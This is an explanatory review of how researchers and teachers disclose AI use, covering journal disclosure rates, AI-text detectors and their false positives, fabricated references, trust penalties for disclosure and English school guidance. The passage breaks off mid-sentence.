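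> In October and November 2026 I used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) to write the code that compares pupils' reading scores. The first version excluded 40 of the 412 pupils because their final scores were missing. I found this by counting the pupils before and after the analysis. The paper now reports the results both without these pupils and with estimates of their missing scores, and a colleague who was not involved in the study tested the final code. The code and anonymised data are in the online supplement. The model also summarised twelve papers I had chosen. I read all twelve and corrected two summaries. I wrote the manuscript myself. The model then edited the English in every section, and I compared each edited sentence with my original. The hypothesis and study design are my own, and I am responsible for the whole paper, including any errors in the code.

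The statement covers the code first because the code matters most to the results. Readers can see what went wrong, how the author found the error and how the paper deals with it. Anyone who doubts the analysis can rerun it. The author claims credit for the hypothesis and the prose but not for the first draft of the code, and accepts responsibility for all of it.

Some of this belongs in the methods section, and a journal that allows only two sentences could print a short version and put the rest in the supplement. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly distinguishes a brief notice, which is enough for minor language correction, from a structured record of the tasks, prompts, outputs and checks. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), which draws on interviews with editors of health professions education journals, also advises authors to show how they evaluated AI's influence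 on the work.

The better statement takes perhaps fifteen minutes to write from a log and much longer from memory. It also gives a hostile reader more to criticise, so researchers who expect disclosure to damage their reputation may choose the vague statement instead.

### Can a statement show understanding?

Even the better statement doesn't show that the researcher understands the work, and adding detail wouldn't change that. A researcher who understood nothing about missing scores could publish every word of it after asking the model to find the problem, suggest the remedy and draft the declaration. Mirończuk argues that disclosure records how someone used a model, while responsible use depends on authorial warrant, the ability to understand and defend one's claims.

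GAIDeT's creators admit that their scheme can't guarantee verification. Several academics who helped design DAISY called disclosure an "honour" system, and some feared that a statement about improving grammar could hide much heavier use of AI.

Mirończuk suggests that when journals want a declaration about responsibility, authors should confirm that they followed sound working practices instead of only listing the tasks they gave to AI. Mirończuk accepts that authors can lie about this too, but the wording might draw their attention to the work while they can still change it. Before submitting, they could review which of the model's outputs they accepted, changed or rejected, and why.

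Disclosure still has modest uses that don't depend on the author's understanding. A reader who learns that AI wrote the code can rerun it whether or not the author can explain it. But to find out whether the author understands the analysis, a reviewer has to ask why it is reasonable to estimate those forty scores.

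## Do researchers disclose their use of AI, and can anyone check?

Most published papers contain no AI disclosure statement. Some of their authors didn't use AI, some used it in ways their journal exempts, and others broke the rules. Readers can't tell these cases apart, so researchers have estimated how common AI use is across many papers and compared that with how many authors disclose it.

### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

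The largest comparison is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). It covers the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking, and 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use and two allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

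The estimated share of AI-written text rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that publish mostly open-access papers, and among authors in countries where English isn't the main language.

Few of the policies that He and Bu studied were meant to reduce AI use, although their title implies that the policies failed. Nearly 97% of the policies that set out permitted uses allow AI for writing and editing, and a journal that lets authors use AI if they disclose it has no reason to expect them to use it less. The 27 journals with bans would have been a fairer test, but there were too few of them to analyse. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they may have counted a paper from 2023 under a policy that the journal adopted in 2024.

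A better test of a disclosure policy is whether authors disclose their use of AI. He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. They searched for passages that mentioned AI tools, then used a language model to judge whether each passage disclosed AI help with writing. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, did so. The rate rose from about 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, they estimate, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

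Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so the policies don't seem to have made disclosure much more likely. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

### What word statistics can miss

He and Bu's main method estimates the share of AI-written text in a batch of abstracts from their adjectives, some of which language models use much more often than human authors do. Suppose "pivotal" is one in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in every 1,000 in AI-written ones. A new batch with three in every 1,000 could then be a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text. They do this with all the adjectives at once and choose the mixture that makes the observed frequencies most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation.

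They checked the trend in three other ways. A count of 110 words typical of AI and a comparison with each word's earlier trend agreed closely with the main method, while ZeroGPT, an online AI-text detector, agreed less well.

The method estimates a share for a large group of papers and can't identify any single paper as AI-written. It also can't tell whether an author used AI to polish the English or to write the paper, so the 40 to 1 ratio must include many authors whose journals didn't ask them to disclose. Formulaic technical writing and the habits of second-language writers can also look like AI. In the homework study, the method might detect the polished sentences, but it would miss the code that dropped forty pupils.

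The words that suggest AI use also change over time. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) searched the abstracts of 256 engineering journals for 31 words that language models use especially often. By 2025 these words appeared about twice as often as their earlier trend implied, and over 2023 to 2025 "underscore" appeared 24 times as often as expected. But the total peaked in June 2025 and had fallen by about 12% by December. Between the first and second halves of that year, "showcase" fell by 34% and "crucial" by 21%, while "robust" rose by 32%. Engineers probably kept using AI, but newer models may use other words, and authors may delete the ones readers associate with AI. A method that relies on the vocabulary of older models will therefore tend to underestimate recent use.

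### Why the rates differ so much

Other researchers have counted AI disclosures on submission forms, in published articles and in working papers. The evidence from forms comes from medical journals. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, which have asked authors about AI since August 2023. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) gives the final figures from the Perlis team's research letter in *JAMA*. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, which introduced their questions about AI in April 2024.

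Cokyasar randomly sampled published articles from engineering journals. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers published articles in a field close to education research. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched economics working papers, which economists circulate before a journal accepts them.

| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI | Source |
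|---|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| 2,046 medical education articles | January to July 2025 | 2.5% | *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* |
| More than 105,000 submissions to JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% | MedPage Today |
| Sample of published engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% | Cokyasar |
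| 25,114 submissions to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| Economics working papers | July to October 2026 | About 20% | Fourie |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 2025 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

Some of the variation arises because the rates were measured at different times, and disclosure is rising nearly everywhere. At the JAMA Network it rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the study, and at BMJ journals from 4.5% to 7.3% in six months. In engineering it was 1.1% in 2024 and had more than tripled a year later.

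How a journal asks for disclosure also affects how often authors disclose. In Cokyasar's 2025 sample, 7.0% of Elsevier articles had a disclosure statement, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration. Cokyasar thinks He and Bu probably found so few disclosures because their full texts were mostly open-access copies, and many Elsevier articles are behind a subscription. ICLR, which had the highest rate, encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI in the paper.

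Submission forms also record disclosures that never reach the reader. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open* between September 2023 and May 2025. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles that the same journal published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15 mentioned help with writing from a language model. Even if all 15 were published after the form was introduced, they would make up only about 0.4% of the articles from that period.

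Several things could explain this tenfold difference. The form covers data analysis as well as writing, while Wolfrath and colleagues counted only writing. Across the JAMA Network, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in those accepted or sent back for revision. Some authors may have declared AI use on the form but left it out of the acknowledgements.

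Researchers in different fields report different uses of AI. About four in five of the economics disclosures that Fourie could classify covered coding, data work, literature searches or analysis. Of the 1,431 BMJ journal submissions that disclosed AI use, 1,248 reported using it to improve the writing and only 15 to write code, according to the conference abstract *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Doctors may use AI for code less than economists do, or may not think of code when a form asks about AI.

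AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys asked about any use of AI, not its use on a particular manuscript, so the difference overstates how many authors hid their AI use. But it is too large to be explained entirely by authors who didn't use AI. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported".

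### Why authors stay silent

Most researchers who explain why they didn't disclose their use of AI say it didn't seem important enough to mention. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey in which 75 of 110 researchers who used AI had never disclosed it. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 60% of the 75 said the use was too minor to be worth disclosing, while 56% hadn't thought it necessary. Fewer were unsure how or where to disclose (19%), said nobody had required it (17%) or worried about what others would think (16%).

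This was a small survey in one specialty, and people may find it easier to say that their use was minor than that they were afraid. But the answers fit other evidence. Chemaya and Martin (2024), in *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, surveyed 271 academics. Most thought authors didn't need to report using ChatGPT to fix grammar, but they disagreed about heavier rewriting. In *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a reader's letter, the JAMA Network researchers likewise suggest that authors may differ over which uses to disclose.

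Other authors expect disclosure to count against them. Matsubara describes a double bind in which reviewers may mark down a polished paper that declares AI use, but may also ask why an author with important data and awkward English didn't use it. Few journals say how disclosure affects their judgement of a paper, but the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister title do. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, say there should be no "penalty" for using AI, and that every paper the journals publish must now include a statement about AI use.

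Disclosure also takes time and brings the author no reward. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) says that working out where and how to report under current guidelines can take hours. It compares the problem to data sharing, where researchers complied only when publishers rewarded good practice or punished bad practice. Some authors couldn't give a full account of their AI use. At the editors' panel that Yan and colleagues report, an audience member described consulting many AI models in about a hundred interactions while developing a paper's mathematical models, and could no longer say which AI model had done what.

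A clearer threshold for disclosure would help authors who think their use of AI was too trivial to report, but it would not help those who fear a reviewer's reaction.

### How AI-text detectors work, and where they err

If authors don't disclose their use of AI, an editor could try an AI-text detector. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, because a language model tends to produce likely words and people are less regular. Others are classifiers trained on large sets of human-written and AI-written text to tell the two apart. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also leads to more false accusations.

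Wolfrath and colleagues ran the *JAMA Network Open* articles through a commercial detector, Originality.AI, which estimates the probability that AI generated more than 10% of a text. They flagged every article that scored above 50%. The share flagged rose from none in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Of the 195 flagged articles, six (3.1%) disclosed AI help with writing.

The same study gives a rough idea of the detector's errors. In the months before chatbots became popular, it flagged at most 2.2% of articles. These were probably false positives, though grammar or translation software might account for a few. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used a language model for writing. Some of those may have contained too little AI text to reach the 10% mark, so this isn't a true miss rate.

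Even a detector with a low false positive rate can lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 200 contain substantial AI text. If its detector catches 40% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 80 manuscripts correctly and eight wrongly, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 30 manuscripts contain substantial AI text, it flags 12 correctly and about ten wrongly, so nearly half the flags are wrong. An editor who sees a flag doesn't know how many manuscripts contain AI text, and so can't tell how likely the flag is to be wrong.

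A detector can also identify AI use correctly without helping to enforce the rules. Chemaya and Martin had a GPT model modify abstracts from 2,716 published papers and ran the results through a leading detector. It often gave a high AI score to abstracts in which the model had only corrected the grammar, which many journals let authors do without disclosing it. In Fourie's study, by contrast, the detector flagged only about one in seven economics papers that disclosed AI use, because using AI for code and data work leaves no mark on the prose.

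The risk of being wrongly flagged is greatest for people who write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-generated. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%. Detectors have improved a lot since, and a result for short exam essays may not hold for research papers. Still, Wolfrath and colleagues found that global health articles had the highest flag rate of any subject, 8.6%, and couldn't tell whether the authors had used AI more or the detector had misread people writing in their second language.

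Mirończuk cites Hu's warning about a "style tax", in which authors simplify their grammar and flatten their prose to avoid sounding like a machine. The education researcher, whose third language is English, could feel pressure to do the same whether or not they used AI. A detector score is therefore a reason to ask the author about the manuscript, not evidence of misconduct.

Some authors leave phrases typical of a chatbot's reply in their published papers. Glynn (2024) analysed a collection of such papers in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*. These phrases are much stronger evidence than an AI detector's score, but they identify only authors who pasted text without reading it.

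### Fabricated references

Anyone can check whether a reference is fabricated. An editor can search for the title, follow the identifier that most journal articles now carry, and look at the volume and page where the article should be. Software can do most of this for a whole reference list and leave the doubtful entries to a person. A spelling mistake or an obscure book can cause a false alarm, which the author can settle by producing the work, but authors have no similar way to prove that they wrote a sentence themselves.

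Such references get past peer review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detectors, reported at least 100 fabricated references in 51 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Several reviewers had approved each paper. The organisers said that wrong references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

Springer Nature was stricter in 2025, when it retracted a machine learning textbook. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers corrections and retractions, had checked 18 of the book's 46 references and found that two-thirds of those either didn't exist or contained substantial errors. *Polar Research* rejects a paper over one invented reference.

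The NeurIPS organisers have a point, because a paper with one false reference may still contain a sound experiment. But a false reference shows that the authors cited something they hadn't opened, and readers may reasonably wonder what else they didn't check. Rejecting a manuscript for a false reference is reasonable, since the authors can correct the list and submit elsewhere. Before retracting a published paper, an editor should find out whether the false reference supported anything important.

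Checking that references exist can also be done without knowing whether AI was involved. People have always copied citations without reading the sources, and an invented source misleads readers whether a person or an AI invented it. But the check doesn't catch real sources cited for claims they don't support, which only someone who reads the cited work will notice. As web search makes invented references rarer, their absence will gradually become weaker evidence that the authors read what they cite.

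### Is an unenforceable rule worth having?

Perlis told MedPage Today that journals have to trust authors about AI "as we do for other aspects of their submissions". Competing interests can be easier to check, though. In the United States a public database lists drug companies' payments to doctors, so a reader can sometimes catch a false declaration, but there is no comparable public record of conversations with a chatbot.

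Perlis adds that declaring AI use makes authors consider, at least for a moment, that they are responsible for the whole article. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A disclosure rule also gives a journal grounds to act if someone discovers undeclared use later, for instance by rerunning the code. The rising disclosure rates at the JAMA Network and BMJ journals suggest that some authors answer honestly when asked directly on a form.

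Authors who disclose using AI to polish their English may face suspicion that competitors avoid by not disclosing the same use. When most people ignore a disclosure rule, editors can also enforce it selectively against authors they already distrust or whose prose an AI detector flags.

*Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues that undeclared use of AI is misconduct in principle because it may manipulate the research process and produce unreliable knowledge, which is a kind of falsification. That reasoning applies to a researcher who hides that a model generated the data, but not to one who hides a grammar correction, because the correction doesn't change the findings.

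A rule requiring researchers to disclose AI use is easiest to defend where a false answer could do harm and somebody might discover it. Code, data and analysis meet both conditions, since an editor can ask for the files and a reader can rerun them, but polished prose usually meets neither. This supports Hosseini and colleagues' view that disclosing writing help should be voluntary, though they argue more from credit than from enforcement. Translation is harder to classify, because a bad one can change a finding, but an editor can ask to see the original.

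### Records, guarantors and limits on volume

Hu would have journals look at how authors worked instead of scoring the finished text. An author could keep dated drafts, the paper's file history, and notes on which AI suggestions they rejected. If a detector wrongly flagged the paper, the author could show an editor the drafts. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a disclosure statement can help in the same way, because the author made it before anyone became suspicious.

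Requiring such records from everyone would be a mistake. Earp and colleagues, who oppose compulsory sharing of prompts, expect that the work of assembling them would lead some otherwise honest researchers not to declare their use of AI at all. Records can also be faked, since a model can write a rough first draft as easily as a polished final one. Editors should ask for them only after finding a specific problem, such as a result that nobody can reproduce.

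Under Schuklenk's proposal, a guarantor would vouch for the paper however it was written, so editors would not need to investigate the prose. Fabricated references would matter more, because they are among the few signs of a worthless guarantee that editors can find before publication.

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, has tried limiting quantity. On 1 October 2026 it restricted each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

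Enforcing the limit doesn't require determining whether AI wrote a paper, so it can't lead to false accusations of AI use. But the limit treats a careful, productive researcher the same as someone who posts whatever a model generates, and a research group can get round it by having different members submit. It also hasn't reduced total submissions so far. They reached 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. If most of the growth comes from many people each posting one or two papers, a limit on individuals will do little to slow it.

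## Does disclosing AI use cost trust?

Some researchers keep quiet about using AI because they expect disclosure to count against them. Most experiments suggest that people do usually trust a person or a text a little less once they learn that AI helped. But in a study of research abstracts, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers who knew what AI had done trusted the work at least as much as readers who had to guess.

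### The transparency dilemma

The best-known evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025) gives the results of three in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way.

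On a seven-point scale, a 16% drop could mean a fall from 5.0 to 4.2. The percentages don't show how much people's ratings varied, so they are hard to compare with the results of other experiments.

Glessmer (2025), who blogs about university teaching, adds that a teacher who disclosed AI grading earned less trust than one who said nothing or one who used a human teaching assistant. The comparison with the assistant shows that students objected to more than a teacher handing over the marking.

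In 2023, Niszczota and Conway made a similar comparison, asking 402 Americans with no special expertise to judge a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. According to Mirończuk, participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate work. They knew which task the researcher had delegated but not whether anyone had checked the result. Models made far more mistakes in 2023 than they do now, so expecting less accurate work was also more reasonable then.

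In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use may lower trust. They analysed written interviews and then ran experiments with invented scenarios. People saw AI use as a departure from the normal way of doing a job, as a sign of less commitment to it, and as a reason to doubt that the work reflected the person's own judgement. The researchers think these doubts arise in that order and then lower trust. The order is hard to prove, because someone who already distrusts a person may also rate that person's effort lower.

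### What this means for teachers

The Arizona result is the closest evidence on how students judge teachers who admit to using AI, but it concerns grading. Students expect a grade to reflect their teacher's judgement of their work, so a pupil may mind an AI-drafted worksheet on the seasons less than an AI-marked essay. These experiments didn't test pupils or parents.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments* followed biology undergraduates who revised their work using feedback from AI, other students and their instructor without knowing the source. Once they knew the sources, they rated the instructor's feedback the most useful and trustworthy. The students gave no ratings before they knew, so the study can't show whether they preferred the feedback itself or were influenced by knowing it came from their instructor. An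 experiment by Walker and colleagues, which Akpinar and colleagues summarise, could separate these effects. Students preferred ChatGPT's correct answers to those of experts when they didn't know the source, but leaned towards the human answers when the sources were labelled.

### The same text with a different label

Several researchers have shown people identical texts and changed only what the label said about AI. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues did this with 1,500 US adults in December 2024, after registering their hypotheses in advance. Everyone saw four real health messages posted by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As far as the researchers knew, the messages had been made without AI. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the message, some saw a label denying AI use, and others saw no label.

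An AI label lowered a message's credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Messages labelled as edited by AI were no more credible than those labelled as generated by AI, and denying AI use did not make a message more credible than saying nothing about it.

Participants who saw an AI label also learned slightly less. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower. The paper describes this as retaining 17% less information, but participants got about 79% of the questions right, so the loss was probably around three percentage points. If the same happened in a classroom, a note about AI would make a good worksheet slightly less effective, though adults reading health posts are not much like pupils with a teacher.

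Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found an effect of about the same size in creative writing. Their 16 experiments involved 27,491 people, according to the trade-press report *The authenticity penalty* (2026). Readers rated a text 6.2% lower (0.24 standard deviations) if they believed AI was involved in writing it. If two readers rated the same story and only one believed AI was involved, that reader would give the lower rating about 57 times in 100. Saying that a person had worked with the AI didn't remove the penalty.

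### Why Akpinar's readers reacted differently

Akpinar and colleagues recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They took 150 abstracts that researchers had written before ChatGPT's release and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, produce two other versions of each, one by editing the original abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the full paper.

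Each participant rated three abstracts. The researchers told 36 of them how each abstract was written and asked the other 33 to guess. Those 33 guessed right 35 times out of 98, no better than chance. They thought AI had written or edited 18 of the 32 abstracts that were entirely the work of humans.

This table gives the average trust ratings on a scale from −2 to +2.

| How the abstract came about | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
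|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote it | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Researchers wrote it and AI edited it | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI wrote it from the paper | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency increased trust in all three kinds of abstract. For the fully AI-written ones, they base this on the trust rating being clearly above zero only among readers who knew that AI had written them. But those readers' rating was 0.54, barely higher than the 0.51 from readers who didn't know. Trust rose clearly only when readers learned that a person had written the abstract, with or without AI editing.

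The readers who knew the source provide the fairer test of whether disclosure lowers trust. They trusted AI-edited abstracts about as much as human ones, so disclosing AI editing did not noticeably lower trust. They rated AI-written abstracts 0.24 points lower than human ones, which looks like the usual drop in trust, though the sample is too small to be sure. When they saw all three versions side by side, 55% preferred the edited one.

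The experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they used different participants, had them judge different things and, most importantly, compared disclosure with different alternatives.

| Experiments | Who judged | Alternative to disclosed AI use | Result of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann's 13 | Students, investors, clients and others | Silence or, for grading, a human assistant | Less trust in the person or firm |
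| Niszczota and Conway | 402 US lay people | A PhD student doing the task | Less trust in the researcher |
| Long and colleagues | 1,500 US adults | No label, or a denial | Less credible message |
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 people | No AI involvement | Lower ratings of the text |
| Akpinar and colleagues | 69 machine learning specialists | Having to guess | More trust if a person wrote the text, little change if AI did |

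Disclosing AI use lowers trust if readers would otherwise have assumed that a person did all the work, and raises it if they would have suspected heavier AI use. In an invented example, readers give human work a trust score of 6, AI-edited work 5 and AI-drafted work 3. If they think one in ten papers without a disclosure is AI-drafted and the rest are human work, they give such papers an average score of 5.7, so disclosing AI editing lowers the score by 0.7. If they think half are AI-drafted, the average is 4.5, and the same disclosure raises the score by 0.5.

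In Long's experiment, people who saw no label apparently did not suspect AI use. The guessers in Akpinar's study had to consider AI because the survey asked them about it. Ordinary journal readers are probably somewhere in between, and they are likely to become more suspicious as AI use spreads.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction found a paper less credible when they suspected AI use. The reviewers were often wrong about which papers AI had helped write.

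### The cost of being found out

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. Long and colleagues measured this difference using health messages. Some participants saw the messages without a label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had chosen not to say so. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower (about a third of a standard deviation) than participants who had seen an AI label from the start.

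Disclosing AI use at the outset made the messages less credible but did little harm to trust in the CDC. The paper also reports that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by an average of 0.18 points, but that figure probably includes the group that learned the AI use had been concealed.

Undisclosed AI use also gets discovered in teaching. The Star's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it* (2025) reports that Ella Stapleton, a student at Northeastern University in the United States, found an instruction to ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" in a business professor's lecture notes on leadership. She complained and asked for a refund of her tuition fees for the course, which the university refused.

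Someone who cares only about reputation has reason to stay silent when exposure is unlikely. If being found out would lose them three times as much trust as disclosing, silence loses them less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a polished paragraph the chance is much lower, because no detector can prove that AI polished it. It is higher for a reference that doesn't exist or a prompt left in a handout. This helps to explain why so few authors disclose, but doesn't justify their silence. Long and colleagues call concealment ethically questionable even when it works.

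### Is a penalty for honesty unfair?

Schilke and Reimann point out that people who comply with a disclosure rule lose trust, even when their work is as good as anyone else's. An author who ignores the rule keeps readers' trust and is unlikely to be caught. Students may also be penalised for disclosing. University of Economics – Varna's *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure* summarises a study by Vetter and colleagues in which undergraduates who disclosed AI use faced accusations more often than those who hid it. Students who hear of such cases will learn to hide their own AI use.

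Under rules like Elsevier's, people who write in a second language have to declare AI editing more often than native speakers, so they will lose trust more often even if readers penalise every declaration equally.

It is less clear whether writers who are suspected of using AI more often are also penalised more each time. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed people press releases by invented freelance writers and varied the names and photographs. Participants were more likely to suspect writers of using AI if their profiles suggested that they came from East Asia. Participants gave lower ratings to anyone they suspected and were less willing to hire them, but the penalty was no larger for writers who seemed to be from East Asia.

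Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, found that 1,970 human raters and 2,520 language-model raters gave lower scores to writing with an AI disclosure. The penalty depended on the author's race or gender only among the model raters. An editor who lets a model score submissions could therefore penalize some authors more than others for disclosing AI use.

Not disclosing AI use doesn't fully protect second-language writers from suspicion either. One of Akpinar's readers first thought that a human-written abstract was by a non-native speaker, then decided that a language model might have written it. Writers who already attract this suspicion may benefit from stating truthfully that AI only corrected their English.

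People can claim a right to information that would change their judgement. An author who hides AI use because readers would care about it decides for them what they may take into account. Journals make authors declare drug company funding because readers trust industry-funded trials less, and few people think this is unfair to honest companies.

But that principle is too broad. Learning an author's name or university also changes people's judgement, and many journals hide both from reviewers for that reason. A better test is whether the information would make the reader's judgement more accurate. In Long's experiment it made judgement less accurate, because people lost confidence in messages that AI hadn't made. If AI polished the English of a paper, readers can judge the result by reading it, so marking the paper down for the polishing is mostly prejudice.

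Reviewers can't see whether anyone tested the code, so it makes sense for them to be more cautious about code that AI wrote. Losing some trust by disclosing AI use is no more unfair to the education researcher than the effect of a funding declaration. The penalty would be fairer if reviewers also tested the code of authors who declared nothing, since human programmers make errors such as dropping pupils with missing scores too.

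Readers may also want to know whose work they are praising. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that readers credited writers with less ownership of a text when they learned that AI had edited it. Ownership matters much more for an essay than for a paper whose value lies in its data.

Fairness, like enforceability, therefore supports requiring disclosure of AI use for code, data and analysis but not for language help. Disclosing language help does more to expose second-language writers to prejudice than to inform readers.

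### What might reduce the penalty

A softer label alone may not help. Schilke and Reimann's participants still lost trust when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed its output. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones. But that result only compares the two labels, so it can't show that "AI-assisted" messages are as credible as messages with no disclosure.

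Explaining what AI did has worked better than only labeling a text as AI-generated. Long and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which most people assumed the label meant that AI had written the whole text. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped to draft the text or make it clearer, the penalty for the label disappeared.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, however, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that detailed disclosures on news stories lowered readers' trust, while one-line disclosures did not. This is another reason to keep the visible statement short, provided it still names the most important check.

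Kent State University's *GAI Use Disclosure* offers instructors a sentence for the course outline saying that they have "reviewed and edited" all AI-assisted material for accuracy. This is better than only stating that AI was used, but it is no more specific than the reassurance that failed in Arizona. A teacher could write on the seasons worksheet, "AI drafted this sheet. I checked the daylight figures against an almanac." Pupils could repeat this check, and the teacher has another reason to look up the figures because the statement has to be true.

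Common rules could also make disclosure seem less unusual, which matters if people distrust AI use partly because it departs from normal practice. Polishing text with AI is already normal among academics, and more than 90% of the 5,229 researchers in a *Nature* survey cited by Mirończuk found AI editing and translation acceptable in at least some conditions. If every paper carried a short statement in the same place, having one would no longer single anyone out. For university teaching material, EDUCAUSE's *From Prompt to Practice* proposes a shared framework with four levels of transparency.

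Even if every author stated whether they had used AI, the penalty for disclosing it wouldn't disappear at once. According to FIU, an experiment on creative work found that employees who declared they hadn't used AI gained nothing over those who said nothing, so authors who write "no AI used" would have little advantage over those who now stay silent. But in Long's experiment, messages that denied AI use were still 0.23 points more credible than those that disclosed it, and authors who disclose would face a similar gap until attitudes change. The University of Arizona says it isn't clear that attitudes will change.

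People may judge AI use more kindly when they think the user is good at it. Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026), in *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, asked 406 Chinese students to think of a classmate who used AI. Students trusted heavier users slightly less (a correlation of −0.19), but not if they thought the classmate understood AI well. The survey can't show what caused what, and people may judge a teacher or researcher differently from a classmate. Still, it is a reason for a disclosure to describe a check of the AI's output that took some skill.

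Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding statements about language help during peer review. This would leave reviewers to guess, as Akpinar's less trusting readers had to. A journal could avoid this by telling reviewers that its authors may use AI to improve their English and that they have declared any other use.

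## What do school authorities require of teachers who use AI?

A teacher who uses AI to draft a worksheet may have to follow rules set by the school, by the district or ministry above it and, in the European Union, by a law on AI. Some of these rules are binding, others are only advice, and several changed during 2026.

### England

The Department for Education, which sets policy for English schools, lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, create resources, mark work and give feedback. Its *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) says teachers have to check that AI output is accurate and appropriate, and that final responsibility lies with them and their school. A head therefore can't treat an error in an AI-drafted worksheet as the teacher's problem alone. The department took much the same position in the October 2023 version of its policy paper, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*.

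The most practical instructions are in the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools*, which the ministry last revised in March 2026. Staff should:

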